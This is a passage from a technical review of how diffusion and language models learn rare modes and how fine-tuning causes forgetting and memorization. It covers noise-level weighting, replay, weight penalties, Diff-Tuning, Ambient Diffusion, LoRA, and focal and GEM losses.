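score = −x/Γ + (aₜμ/Γ)·tanh(z + ½ log(ω/(1−ω))), with z = aₜ(μ·x)/Γ.

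The first term points toward the center, and the second points toward one of the modes. The tanh equals the probability that the noised image x came from the first mode minus the probability that it came from the second. Inside the tanh, z is the evidence from the image about which mode it came from. The other term inside the tanh represents how common the first mode is, which we know before looking at the image, and it is the only place the mode weight ω appears in the score.

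If the first mode has a 5 percent share, then ω = 0.05 and the shift is ½ log(0.05/0.95) = −1.47. The table shows the value of the tanh with and without this shift.

| Evidence z | Equal shares | First mode has a 5 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At z = 0.5, the image looks slightly more like the first mode. If the modes have equal shares of the data, the probability that the image came from the first mode is 73 percent. If the first mode has only a 5 percent share, the probability is 12.5 percent, and the score points the other way. At z = 10, the two probabilities agree to six decimal places.

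For noised images from the first mode, z has mean Λ and standard deviation √Λ. With 64 dimensions, a spread σ of 1 and a fairly low noise level (t = 0.5 in the paper's units, where aₜ = e⁻ᵗ), Λ is about 24, so z is typically between 19 and 28. At that noise level, a model with the wrong mode weights predicts the noise almost exactly as well as one with the right weights, so the loss has almost no gradient that could correct the weights.

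*Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* proves this for a small network with the same form as the exact score, trained at a single noise level. The network first fits one broad cloud to all the data, then finds the direction μ in a number of steps proportional to d. If the noise level is low, its estimate of the shift stays at its starting value in the high-dimensional limit, however long training lasts. Near the speciation time, the network learns the direction and the shift together. In simulations with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, one mode had a share of 80 percent and the networks began with an even split. The learned share of that mode stayed at 50 percent at low noise and rose to 80 percent at the speciation time.

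Real training covers all noise levels at once with a single network. The paper therefore also tests a more general network on the same kind of data in 64 dimensions, changing only how much each noise level counts in the loss. With uniform weighting, the generated samples first split almost evenly between the two modes and only later reached the correct 80 percent share for the larger one, so stopping training early would have kept the wrong split. When noise levels near the speciation time counted more, the network learned the modes and their shares at the same time.

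The effect was not visible in images of handwritten threes and sixes, 80 percent of them sixes. The diffusion and flow-matching versions both learned the proportion of sixes at about the same time as the shapes of the digits. The paper's explanation is that threes and sixes are less cleanly separated than the artificial modes, which leaves a narrower range of noise levels where the two versions could differ. The versions also differed in more than their weighting, so this comparison neither confirms nor refutes the theory. Threes also made up 20 percent of the images, so they were not a rare mode.

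### How the choice of noise levels matters

The paper compares flow matching with an idealized diffusion recipe that gives the same weight to every tenfold range of Λ. Flow matching gives about √(d/Λ) times as much weight, so near the speciation time it gives about √d times as much, or eight times as much in 64 dimensions. Practical diffusion recipes use other schedules, so the weight near speciation has to be calculated for each.

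Aranguri and Insulla (2024), in *Phase-aware Training Schedule Simplifies Learning in Flow-Based Generative Models*, studied how a small flow-based network learns mode weights. Previous work had found that the phase in which a model learns how probable each mode is disappears as the dimension grows, unless the schedule changes. This may be because speciation in flow matching happens when the image makes up only about 1/√d of the mixture, which is 1 percent for 10,000 dimensions. If training draws that fraction evenly between 0 and 1, only about 1.5 percent of draws fall within a factor of two of the speciation time. Each of these draws counts heavily in the flow-matching loss, so the total weight there can still be larger than in diffusion.

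Aranguri and Insulla stretched this part of the schedule so that it no longer disappears. The network then learned the probability of each mode in one phase and the spread within the modes in the next. They also propose a method for finding the noise levels where training most improves a chosen feature, and report preliminary experiments on real data.

Networks trained near the speciation time also learn large differences between modes faster than subtle ones. *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* describes an experiment that used flow matching to train a network on digits tinted red or green. The network learned the shapes of the digits at nearly the same speed whatever the strength of the tint, but it learned weaker tints later, taking almost ten times as many steps for the weakest as for the strongest. If a rare disease differs from a common one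 only in a small detail, a network would probably learn it slowly both because it is rare and because the difference is subtle. The theory predicts that at low noise, however, the network learns large and subtle differences at the same speed.

### When a very rare class becomes visible

The theory so far assumes that a mode's share stays fixed as the number of dimensions grows. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also covers classes whose share shrinks as the dimension N grows. The share is N^−a, with a between 0 and 1. The paper's network has a fixed random first layer, and training adjusts only the last layer, which makes the equations solvable.

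What this network can learn about a class depends on how far the class's center stands out from random variation in the network's features. At diffusion time t, the strength of that signal is proportional to e^(−2t)·N·b, where b is the class's share. The network can infer the class once the strength reaches about 1, which happens at

t = ½ log(N·b) = (1 − a)/2 · log N.

A class with an ordinary share becomes inferable at about ½ log N, the speciation time, which is 4.6 for N = 10,000. A class with a 1 percent share (a = 0.5) becomes inferable only at 2.3. The image is multiplied by e⁻ᵗ, which is 0.01 at the first time and 0.1 at the second, so the rare class needs a signal ten times as strong. The sampler starts at high t and works down, so it has to remove much more noise before the network can recognize the rare class. In simulations with up to 5,000 dimensions, the times approached the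 predictions as N grew.

These are times along the sampling path, not training steps, and they describe a simple network. The exact score would reflect the class much earlier. By the tanh formula, the evidence in a typical image from a 1 percent mode outweighs the shift of −2.3 once Λ passes 2.3, but Nicoletti and colleagues' network needs a Λ of about 100. A more flexible network might therefore close much of this gap.

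### Variance and learning order

Nicoletti and colleagues also asked which of two classes the network learns first. They defined a class's learning time as the training step at which the network's error on new examples of that class is lowest. This part of the analysis uses low noise (t = 0.01).

Class variance, meaning how much the examples within a class differ, had the largest effect on the order of learning. The network learned the class with higher variance earlier. It also learned classes with centers closer to the origin earlier. Class imbalance had a secondary effect, but it could reverse the order. With strong enough undersampling of the high-variance class, the network learned the low-variance class first.

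In this model, the speed of learning still depends on gradient share, through a matrix that sums the contributions of all the classes, each weighted by its share. But a class's contribution also grows with its variance, so a rare class with very diverse examples can be learned before a more common, uniform one.

To check this on real images, Nicoletti and colleagues trained a standard diffusion model on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They paired sneakers, the class with the lowest pixel variance, with each of the nine other classes in turn. Each training set had 8,000 images, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were sneakers. At each of 32 points during training, they generated 500 images and counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. They then compared when a third of each class's generated images were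 copies.

In the two pairings shown in detail, sneakers with coats and sneakers with bags, the model copied the higher-variance class before the sneakers. The gap was generally larger when the partner class had more variance, and it usually shrank when the partner class made up more of the data. The ordering by variance held across the different proportions. These results support the theory about variance, but they measure when the model starts copying each class, not when it first learns to draw it. The theory predicts that the model learns a scarce class later but copies it sooner.

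### How much imbalance matters

Brandon and colleagues found that a mode's share of the data largely determines when the network learns it, while Nicoletti and colleagues found that share matters less than variance. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Brandon and colleagues gave all their artificial clusters the same spread, so little besides share could affect the order. In Nicoletti and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiment, the classes differed in several ways, but their shares differed by at most a factor of three. By Brandon and colleagues' power law, a threefold difference in share changes the learning time by a factor of only 2.2, which differences in variance could easily outweigh. A 50-fold difference would change it by a factor of about 17.

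The order in which a model learns modes therefore probably depends mostly on imbalance when a mode is rare, and on other properties of the modes when their shares are similar. This is an inference, because neither experiment varied share and variance together over a wide range.

The findings also differ because Nicoletti and colleagues studied learning order at low noise, where the network mostly refines details within each class. The two-mode theory predicts that a network learns almost nothing about mode weights from training at that noise level. A network could therefore reach a low error on a rare class at low noise and still generate that class at the wrong rate.

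### What this implies for pretrained models

All of these models were trained from scratch, and none of the papers tests fine-tuning. What follows for a pretrained model is inference.

A pretrained model may learn each mode with less delay. The staircase in Brandon and colleagues' linear network depends on weights that start near zero, whereas a pretrained network starts with large weights that already represent many features. If it can already generate a rare mode, fine-tuning only has to adjust that mode. Rare examples still contribute a small share of the gradient, so they supply little correction if updates for the common ones damage the rare mode.

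Mode weights may be slower to adapt. In the two-mode theory, training at low noise leaves the shift at its starting value, which was an even split for a network trained from scratch and would be the mode weights of the source for a pretrained model. Suppose a disease appears in 0.5 percent of the images in the pretraining data and in 5 percent of the images a hospital uses for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning focuses on low noise, the model might learn exactly how the disease looks on the hospital's scanner but still generate it in only 0.5 percent of its images.

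The same persistence could protect a mode that the target sample lacks. Fine-tuning near the speciation time would push that mode's weight toward zero, its share in the sample, while fine-tuning at low noise would leave the source's weight in place. Yang and colleagues' theory of few-shot fine-tuning assumes that mode weights carry over from source to target, and concentrating fine-tuning on low noise levels may be one way to make that happen. The better choice of noise level depends on whether the source or the sample gives a more accurate estimate of how common the mode is. A small sample gives only a rough estimate, so the source may well be more accurate.

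Real networks may not behave this neatly. They have no separate parameter for each mode's weight, and because they use the same parameters at every noise level, training at low noise can also change what the model does at high noise. A researcher could test the idea by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the same images with several noise-level weightings and counting how often each mode appears in the output.

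## Forgetting and memorization during fine-tuning

Long fine-tuning on few examples narrows a model in two ways. The model forgets variety it learned in pretraining, because fine-tuning on the target examples doesn't reward keeping it. It also memorizes the target examples, so its outputs shift from following their general patterns to nearly copying them.

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) tracked forgetting and memorization in language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on limited amounts of text from twelve domains, including emails and mathematics problems. As the models memorized the fine-tuning text, their loss on it fell toward zero, while their loss on held-out text from the same domain fell and then rose. Their loss on general pretraining text typically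 rose for the whole run, so a model saved at its lowest held-out loss has usually already forgotten some of what it learned in pretraining.

In *DomainStudio*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) observed forgetting before copying in an image model. They fine-tuned a diffusion model of faces on ten pictures of babies and repeatedly generated images from the same two samples of starting noise. As training continued, the two images grew more alike, especially in the eyes and expressions. After 3,000 to 4,000 steps, the model still drew varied babies, but they shared hairstyles and expressions. When the researchers trained models from scratch on 10 or 100 images, the models mostly replicated the training images.

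### When copying begins

For a finite training set, the denoising loss has an exact optimal solution, and a model that reaches it can only reproduce training images. In that solution, the score is a weighted average of vectors pointing toward each training image, with more weight on closer images. As the noise level falls, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight, and the sample converges to it. A diffusion model generates new images only because training stops short of this solution or because the network can't represent it.

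*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) measured how long diffusion models train before they start copying their training images. The networks were trained from scratch on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale photographs of celebrities, and copies were counted with the nearest-neighbor test that Nicoletti and colleagues also used. FID reached its best value after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set, while copying began after about 300 steps per training image. A model trained on 1,000 images therefore generates good images without copying between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With about 330 images, copying begins at about the same time as FID reaches its best value.

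When every step used the whole training set, so that all models had seen each image equally often, copying still started later in proportion to the number of images. The delay therefore doesn't come from larger sets repeating each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to networks learning smooth functions first, while the exact solution is jagged at low noise. Wider networks reached both good quality and copying sooner by the same factor, so a smaller network doesn't widen the window between them in relative terms. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), an overview of this research, treats the proportional delay as established.

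The figure of 300 steps per image does not carry over to fine-tuning. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 8,192 images for 262,144 steps. At step 8,192, the early stopping point, generated images were about as diverse as the dataset. By the end of the run, their similarity to the training images had doubled. The early stopping point is one step per image, but it marks where the held-out loss diverges from the training loss, which happens before visible copying. The network and training settings also differed from those of Bonnaire and colleagues.

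In *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the fine-tuning set. They took models pretrained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces, and fine-tuned them for 50,000 epochs (passes through the data) on subsets of the same datasets. They then generated 1,024 images and counted those within a small perceptual distance of a training image.

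| Images in the subset | Copies, CIFAR-10 | Copies, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | 57.7% |
| 200 | 94.5% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 0.4% | 0% |

Only 58 percent of the generated faces were copies at 100 training images, and a few CIFAR-10 copies remained at 20,000, although Kim and colleagues write that all samples were copies at 100 images and none at 20,000. The CIFAR-10 copy rate still falls steeply between 200 and 1,000 images. These rates cover the whole output, so a rate of 0.8 percent at 2,000 images would be compatible with a 1 percent mode whose samples are mostly copies.

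Language models can start memorizing training examples while their held-out loss is still falling. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. They gave each model the first 12 to 20 tokens of a passage from a training example and checked whether it continued with the next 20 tokens exactly. This copying rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before held-out loss reached its minimum, so the usual rule of stopping at that minimum came too late. One epoch before a model memorized a passage, its output already shared many runs of four to six tokens with that passage. Stopping once this overlap averaged 20 percent across the training set prevented much of the copying with little loss in performance.

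### Common examples before rare ones

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* that diffusion models memorize typical examples before rare ones. The reverse order was also plausible, because once a model has learned the general pattern, rare examples cause most of the remaining loss and so dominate the gradient.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained diffusion models on artificial strings of 16 symbols. Each string starts as one symbol, and rules replace every symbol with a pair, four times over. Each replacement uses one of four possible rules, which allows 6.4 billion valid strings. In one of the four rounds of replacement, some rules were much more common than others, so each string had a known rarity. The training set held 20,000 strings with no duplicates. At each checkpoint, they generated 100,000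 strings and recorded which training strings appeared for the first time. The average time to first appearance rose steadily with rarity.

Copying also began with fragments. A model that has learned the rules perfectly will still produce some fragments that occur in the training set, so the count needs a correction. If f is the share of all valid fragments that the training set contains, and a share g of the generated fragments are in it, the excess is

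λ = (g − f) / (1 − f).

With f = 0.2 and g = 0.36, λ is 0.2, as if the model copied one fragment in five and generated the rest fairly. This excess rose before the model copied any complete string, and it rose first for fragments from common rules.

The model's mode weights became less accurate in the same period. Its generated strings had at first come to match the rule frequencies in the training set, but as copying began, the model overproduced common rules and underproduced rare ones, possibly because it reassigned capacity from rare rules to storing examples. The mismatch shrank again only later. A model trained on 10,000 celebrity photographs went through a similar phase. After it reached a good FID but before it copied much, its faces drifted toward common combinations of attributes. This phase lasted longer in a smaller model.

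These results seem to conflict with the theory of Nicoletti and colleagues, in which a scarce class is learned later but copied sooner. However, the two concern different kinds of rarity. Nicoletti and colleagues compared whole classes with few or many examples, while most of the strings differed in the rules applied after the first choice. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made the first choice uneven, which is closest to having rare classes, the preference for common examples weakened. Their measure also depends on how often a model generates an example, so a rare example that the model has stored but seldom produces counts as a late copy. Several studies of language models have also found rare texts overrepresented among the memorized ones. The claim that models copy common examples first is therefore well supported for diffusion models with uneven features, less certain for rare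 classes, and unresolved for language models.

### When to stop

Early stopping means ending a run before copying starts, usually when the held-out loss begins to rise. In the experiments on strings, that point generally came shortly before the drift toward common rules. A developer who saves checkpoints too infrequently can end up with a model from the middle of the drift, which copies little but still neglects rare modes.

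Common and rare modes also reach their best points at different times. In the runs by Bonnaire and colleagues, a model trained on 1,000 images produced good samples at 100,000 steps and copies of its training images at 300,000. By the power law of Brandon and colleagues, a mode with a 1 percent share takes about 17 times as long to appear as one with a 50 percent share. If the common mode is ready at 100,000 steps, the rare one would be ready at 1.7 million, long after copying has begun. The set would need about 5,700 images, 57 of them showing the rare mode, for that mode to be ready before copying begins. This estimate combines measurements on very different networks, so only its direction deserves much trust.

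The best time to stop fine-tuning a pretrained model depends on where the rare mode comes from. If the source model can generate a mode that the target sample lacks, every step of fine-tuning is likely to make that mode rarer, and the best checkpoint for it is the first. If only the sample contains the mode, the best checkpoint may come late, after the model has begun to copy common examples. No single stopping point suits both kinds of mode. The conflict won't show up in the held-out loss, because that loss is an average that a 1 percent mode barely affects. A developer who knows which rare modes matter can save several checkpoints and inspect each mode separately, but if the sample has only five photographs of a condition, few can be held out for this.

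### Replaying source data

The most direct way to stop a model from forgetting is to keep training it on what it already knows. DreamBooth, a method for teaching a text-to-image model a particular subject from a few photographs, does this with the model's own output. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model generates images for a general prompt such as "a house". The target photographs get a prompt with a new marker word, "a [V] house". Fine-tuning then adds a prior-preservation loss on the generated images,

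L_prior = average of ‖ε̂_source(xₜ, "a house") − ε̂(xₜ, "a house")‖²,

which penalizes the new model for predicting different noise from the old one.

DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss protects the general prompt but leaves the new prompt largely unprotected. Zhu and colleagues used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on ten Van Gogh paintings of houses. The model overfitted severely without this loss, and adding the loss did not stop it from replicating training images. When they fine-tuned on ten pictures of wrecked cars and prompted for trains in the same style, the DreamBooth model generated trains together with wrecked cars.

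Bethune and colleagues replayed real pretraining text instead, drawing each training example from the pretraining set with probability p and from the target set otherwise. With p = 1 percent, the models forgot little, and the loss on the target domain hardly changed. Over 1,500 fine-tuning runs they found that the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning follows

L_pt = L⁰_pt + A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)·N)^α + E,

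where L⁰_pt is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of target tokens and N is the number of parameters. The other constants depend on the domain. In this formula, replay has the same effect as a larger model. For scientific papers from the arXiv collection, B is 544, so 1 percent of replay acts like a model 6.4 times as large and cuts the middle term by 75 percent. For mathematics problems, which differ most from ordinary text, the cut is about 96 percent, and for English Wikipedia it is about half.

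Under the formula, forgetting also increases with the amount of target data. This is because Bethune and colleagues compare models at their lowest held-out loss, where a model with more target text devotes more of its capacity to that text. Ten times as much arXiv text doubles the formula's middle term. Small target sets therefore bring a high risk of copying but relatively little forgetting if training stops in time.

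It is less clear how well a 1 percent share of replayed passages protects rare content, because the loss on pretraining text is an average, which can stay low even if the model gets worse on rare kinds of text. A run of 12,000 steps with batches of 64 passages includes about 7,700 replayed passages. A kind of text that makes up 0.1 percent of the pretraining set would appear in about eight of them.

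Kim and colleagues needed far more replay to prevent copying. They fine-tuned on a fixed set of 100 images, but after every 100 passes through it they added one pass through 5,000 images drawn at random from the full collection. About a third of the images the model saw were fresh, and the share of copies in its CIFAR-10 output fell from 99.8 to 32.5 percent. When they added the extra pass after every ten passes instead, five-sixths of the images were fresh and 0.8 percent of the output was copies. The fresh images came from the same distribution as the 100, so this shows the benefit of more target data as much as that of replay.

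### Penalties on weights and distances

Work on generative adversarial networks (GANs) supplied two other ways to hold on to the source. *Few-shot Image Generation with Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2020) penalizes changes to the weights:

penalty = λ·Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢˢ)²,

where θᵢˢ is the pretrained value of weight i. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, is large when a small change in that weight would strongly affect the images the pretrained model generates. The model can then move its unimportant weights freely and keeps the important ones close to where they started.

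*Few-shot Image Generation via Cross-domain Correspondence* (2021) preserves the relations between images during fine-tuning. If two starting noises gave very different faces before fine-tuning, they should give very different sketches afterward. Zhu and colleagues adapted this idea to diffusion models. At each training step, the frozen source model and the fine-tuned model both predict clean images from the same batch of noised ones. For each predicted image, the method computes its similarity to the others in the batch and converts the similarities to probabilities. The loss is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. A further term trains the model to learn fine details from the target images, because plain fine-tuning made the output too smooth.

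To measure variety, Zhu and colleagues generated 1,000 images, assigned each to the most similar of the ten training images, and averaged the perceptual distances between images in each group. A model that only copies its training images would score zero.

| Method | Babies | Sunglasses | Peale portraits | Haunted houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, plain fine-tuning | 0.513 | 0.527 | 0.466 | 0.590 |
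| GAN, weight penalty | 0.560 | 0.550 | 0.541 | 0.579 |
| GAN, distance penalty | 0.583 | 0.581 | 0.564 | 0.620 |
| DomainStudio | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.581 | 0.628 |

DomainStudio clearly improves on plain fine-tuning of the same diffusion model, except on haunted houses, where the difference is within the spread between groups. Its improvement over the GAN with a distance penalty is smaller and often within that spread too. The score rises with any difference between images, whether or not the target distribution contains it, so it can't show whether a rare mode appears at the right rate.

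### Diff-Tuning and the chain of forgetting

All of these methods preserve the source equally at every noise level. In *Diffusion Tuning*, Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested where preserving it is useful. They fine-tuned a diffusion model pretrained on ImageNet, then used the original model for the last steps of sampling. When the original model handled only the last tenth, the images were as good as those from the fine-tuned model or slightly better. When it took over earlier, the images became worse because it pulled them toward its own subjects. Zhong and colleagues call this gradual loss of transferability the chain of forgetting. The model should keep its general ability to remove small amounts of noise, but it has to relearn how to decide what the image shows, which depends on the domain.

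Their method, Diff-Tuning, begins by generating a set of images from the pretrained model. Fine-tuning then minimizes the sum of two losses, with the noise level t scaled to run from 0 to 1:

L_retention = average over source samples of (1 − t)·‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

L_adaptation = average over target images of t·‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

At t = 0.1 the generated source images have nine times the weight of the target images, and at t = 0.9 the weights are reversed. On eight datasets, including birds, cars and food, the average FID was 10.63, compared with 14.36 for full fine-tuning. Each loss helped on its own, and using both helped more. Replaying all 1.2 million real ImageNet images gave worse results than replaying generated ones.

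Diff-Tuning has a drawback for rare modes that an average FID would not show. It relies almost entirely on the target sample at high noise, where, according to the two-mode theory, the model learns mode weights. It should therefore preserve the source model's ability to render fine detail but replace its mode weights with those of the sample, leaving any mode missing from the sample unprotected. Reversing the two weightings would protect that mode, but it would also preserve the source's subjects, which can do a lot of damage, as the takeover experiment showed.

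### Training on noisier data

*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older argument that some memorization is unavoidable. Suppose a dataset of n examples contains a single picture from some group. If the group's true share is far below 1/n, ignoring the picture does little harm, but if the share is about 1/n, ignoring it means failing on that whole share of future cases. A learner can't distinguish the two situations, so when many groups are this rare, the safe course is to fit every lone example. The skin collection fits this description, with 25 conditions that have one photograph each.

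Shah and colleagues show that the argument for fitting rare examples closely weakens as noise increases. Heavy noise merges small groups into larger ones, so rare examples are no longer isolated. A diffusion model needs to fit them closely at low noise, where it generates details, but not at high noise, where it forms the overall structure of the image.

Their method, based on a technique called Ambient Diffusion, keeps clean images away from the high-noise part of training:

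1. Choose a noise level, and make one noisy copy of each training image at that level. The copies stay fixed for the whole run.
2. Below the chosen level, train on the clean images in the usual way.
3. Above it, add further noise to the fixed copies and train the network with a corrected loss that still points it toward the average clean image.

Even a network that memorizes the noisy copies perfectly can't recover the clean images from them. The noise level has to be moderate, because copying returns when it is very low or very high.

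In training from scratch on 1,000 face photographs, the share of generated images that were close copies fell from 33.9 to 7.5 percent, and FID improved from 12.3 to 11.3. With 300 photographs, copies fell from 47.9 to 29.9 percent, and with 3,000 there was almost no copying to remove. The gain largely disappeared in fine-tuning. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, the average similarity to the nearest training image fell only from 0.378 to 0.373. A text-to-image model can learn to link a particular caption to a particular picture, and noise in the picture doesn't break that link. A separate method that addresses captions reduced the similarity to 0.208, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.192.

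Kim and colleagues tried to suppress copying at low noise levels by penalizing scores above a threshold while fine-tuning the face model. A model that copies needs a score that grows without limit as the noise vanishes, because it must pull each sample onto a single point. With the penalty, the share of copies fell from 28.5 to 0.05 percent, and FID improved from 24.3 to 14.4. About 15 percent of the images were still fairly close to a training image. If the argument about lone examples holds, low noise levels are also where a rare mode most needs a close fit, but they did not measure rare modes separately.

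### LoRA and other light fine-tuning

Changing fewer weights may reduce forgetting, and *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) found support for this in image classifiers. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, full fine-tuning of a pretrained network raised accuracy on common classes and lowered it on rare ones. Overall accuracy was 71.6 percent, compared with 73.6 percent from training only the final classification layer. Full fine-tuning had distorted the features of the rare classes, so the features of new images of a rare class no longer resembled those of its training images. Fine-tuning between 0.1 and 2 percent of the weights worked best.

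The results for generators are more mixed. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, LoRA had an average FID of 81.3 on the eight datasets, while full fine-tuning had 14.4. The LoRA figures come from an earlier study, and an FID of 164 on a set of flower photographs suggests that those runs failed to learn the target, perhaps because of their settings. DiffFit, which adjusts only 0.12 percent of the weights, reached 12.8. But training few weights doesn't guarantee a small change to the model. DiffFit uses a learning rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and the total squared change in the weights it trained was 2.4 times as large.

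Light fine-tuning doesn't reliably prevent copying either. Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned only the top layers of an 8-billion-parameter language model and found that unfreezing more layers reduced partial copying in the first epochs but increased it later. The advantage of a lightly tuned model can therefore depend on how long training lasts. A short run is the simplest way to limit both forgetting and copying, as long as the target is close enough to the source for the model to learn it quickly.

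### When retention fails

Retention can't add a mode that the pretrained model lacks. If the pretraining data contained no examples of a newly emerged disease, replaying the model's output only reinforces a distribution without that disease and takes training effort away from the few target examples that show it.

A mode can also be present in the source but poorly represented in the replay. Zhong and colleagues tested replay sets of 5,000 to 200,000 generated images. A mode that the pretrained model produces once in a thousand images would appear about five times in the smallest set. The generated images may also be wrong. Stable Diffusion drew the right object only about half the time for the rarest quarter of classes that Samuel and colleagues tested, so replaying its output for those classes would teach the fine-tuned model the same mistakes. Developers with access to real source images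 can avoid this problem by replaying those instead.

In other cases, the variety the model retains is wrong for the target. After fine-tuning on pictures of ten babies, DomainStudio generated babies in hats, which none of the ten wore. Hats are plausible on babies, but the same penalty doesn't distinguish hats from beards and would push the model to keep any feature that varied among the source faces. *Few-shot Image Generation with Mixup-based Distance Learning* (2021) reports that image quality under the earlier distance penalty depends heavily on how closely the source and target are related.

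Zhao, Cong and Carin (2020), in *On Leveraging Pretrained GANs for Generation with Limited Data*, found that freezing too many pretrained layers makes the generated images worse. They took a GAN pretrained on ImageNet, froze some of its layers and trained the rest on celebrity faces. Freezing the four groups of layers nearest the output image, which handle edges and textures, gave better faces than freezing two. Freezing five or six groups made quality drop quickly, because the additional layers describe objects specific to ImageNet. They used the full set of faces, so the best number of frozen layers could be different with only a few examples.

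The same problem affects mode weights, the proportions in which a model generates each mode, but it is harder to see because every image can look right while a disease appears at the source's rate instead of the target's. As with the choice of noise levels, keeping the source's weights helps only if they are closer to the target's true weights than the sample's are. The developer usually needs outside information, such as a hospital's own records, to know whether they are.

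## Reweighting and reordering the fine-tuning examples

Developers can also keep the same fine-tuning examples and change how much each one counts or when the model sees it. Weighting the examples changes the distribution that minimizes the loss, so the effect lasts however long training runs. If training ends with the ordinary loss on the whole target set, a long enough run should in principle reach the same model regardless of the order in which it saw the examples. Weighting a diffusion model's noise levels is different because it changes what the model learns from each image, not how much each image counts.

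Five of the 656 photographs show the skin condition. Counting each of them ten times raises the condition's share of the loss from 0.76 to 7.1 percent. By the power law of Brandon and colleagues, the model would start to generate the condition after about a fifth as many steps. But a model that fits the weighted loss also generates the condition in 7.1 percent of its images, and the extra weight on the same five photographs makes copying more likely. Weights are most useful when outside information shows that the sample has the wrong proportions. If a hospital's records put the condition's true share at 2 percent, a weight of about 2.7 gives the condition that share of the loss.

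This requires mode labels, which text datasets usually lack. Language model researchers have instead weighted each token by the probability the model currently assigns to it.

### How cross-entropy squeezes out alternatives

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out how one training step moves these scores. The logit of token j changes in proportion to

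qⱼ − pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability the model gives the token, and qⱼ is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for all others. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the text contains the third. The logits then change in the proportions −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1.

Training on a token lowers the scores of all the alternatives, including those that would also have been right. For example, training on the sentence "I like coffee" lowers the score of "tea". This effect stops only when the correct token has a probability of 1, so repeated training on a small dataset can reduce the probabilities of the alternatives to almost nothing. In pretraining, other texts contain "tea" and raise its score again, but a small fine-tuning set may have no such text.

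Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of variety to the model neglecting patterns that are infrequent in the fine-tuning data, which they call ignorance, and forgetting what it learned in pretraining. They combined two existing loss functions, one to counter each cause.

### Focal loss

Focal loss, which researchers first used on unbalanced data in computer vision, multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

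L_focal = −(1 − p)^γ · log p.

Here p is the probability of the correct token, and γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ·p·(1 − p)^(γ−1)·log p.

The table shows this weight for γ = 3, the value Klypa and Cherednichenko chose, and the resulting pull on the correct token's logit.

| Probability of the correct token | Pull under cross-entropy | Focal weight g | Pull under focal loss |
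|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Cross-entropy's gradient on the correct token's logit is 9.5 times as large when the token has probability 0.05 as when it has probability 0.9. With focal loss, the ratio is about 3,100. The increase comes almost entirely from shrinking the gradient for the more probable token, because focal loss's gradient is never more than about 1.3 times that of cross-entropy.

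Focal loss gives more weight to words to which the model assigns low probability, whether or not they are rare in the data. A spelling mistake or a wrong answer in the training text therefore gets the same emphasis as an equally unlikely but valid answer. When a text switches to an uncommon style, focal loss mainly emphasizes the few words where the switch happens, because the words that follow are easier to predict. The probabilities the model gives those few words also determine how often it uses the style.

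### GEM and TOFU

Li and colleagues introduced GEM, short for Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization, to protect plausible alternatives. In its simplest form, a training step lowers only the most probable wrong token and stops as soon as the correct token has become the most probable one. The practical version is softer. It first computes a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities,

p̃ⱼ = pⱼ^(1/β) / (sum of pₖ^(1/β) over all tokens k), with β between 0 and 1,

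and then minimizes

L_GEM = −log p + Σⱼ p̃ⱼ·log pⱼ,

treating p̃ as fixed when it calculates the gradient.

Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that the GEM loss has the same gradient as β times the cross-entropy on the sharpened probabilities. The derivative of log pᵢ with respect to logit j is 1 − pⱼ if i = j and −pⱼ otherwise. The first term of the GEM loss therefore contributes pⱼ − qⱼ to the gradient, and the second contributes p̃ⱼ − pⱼ. Their sum is p̃ⱼ − qⱼ, which is also the gradient of the scaled cross-entropy.

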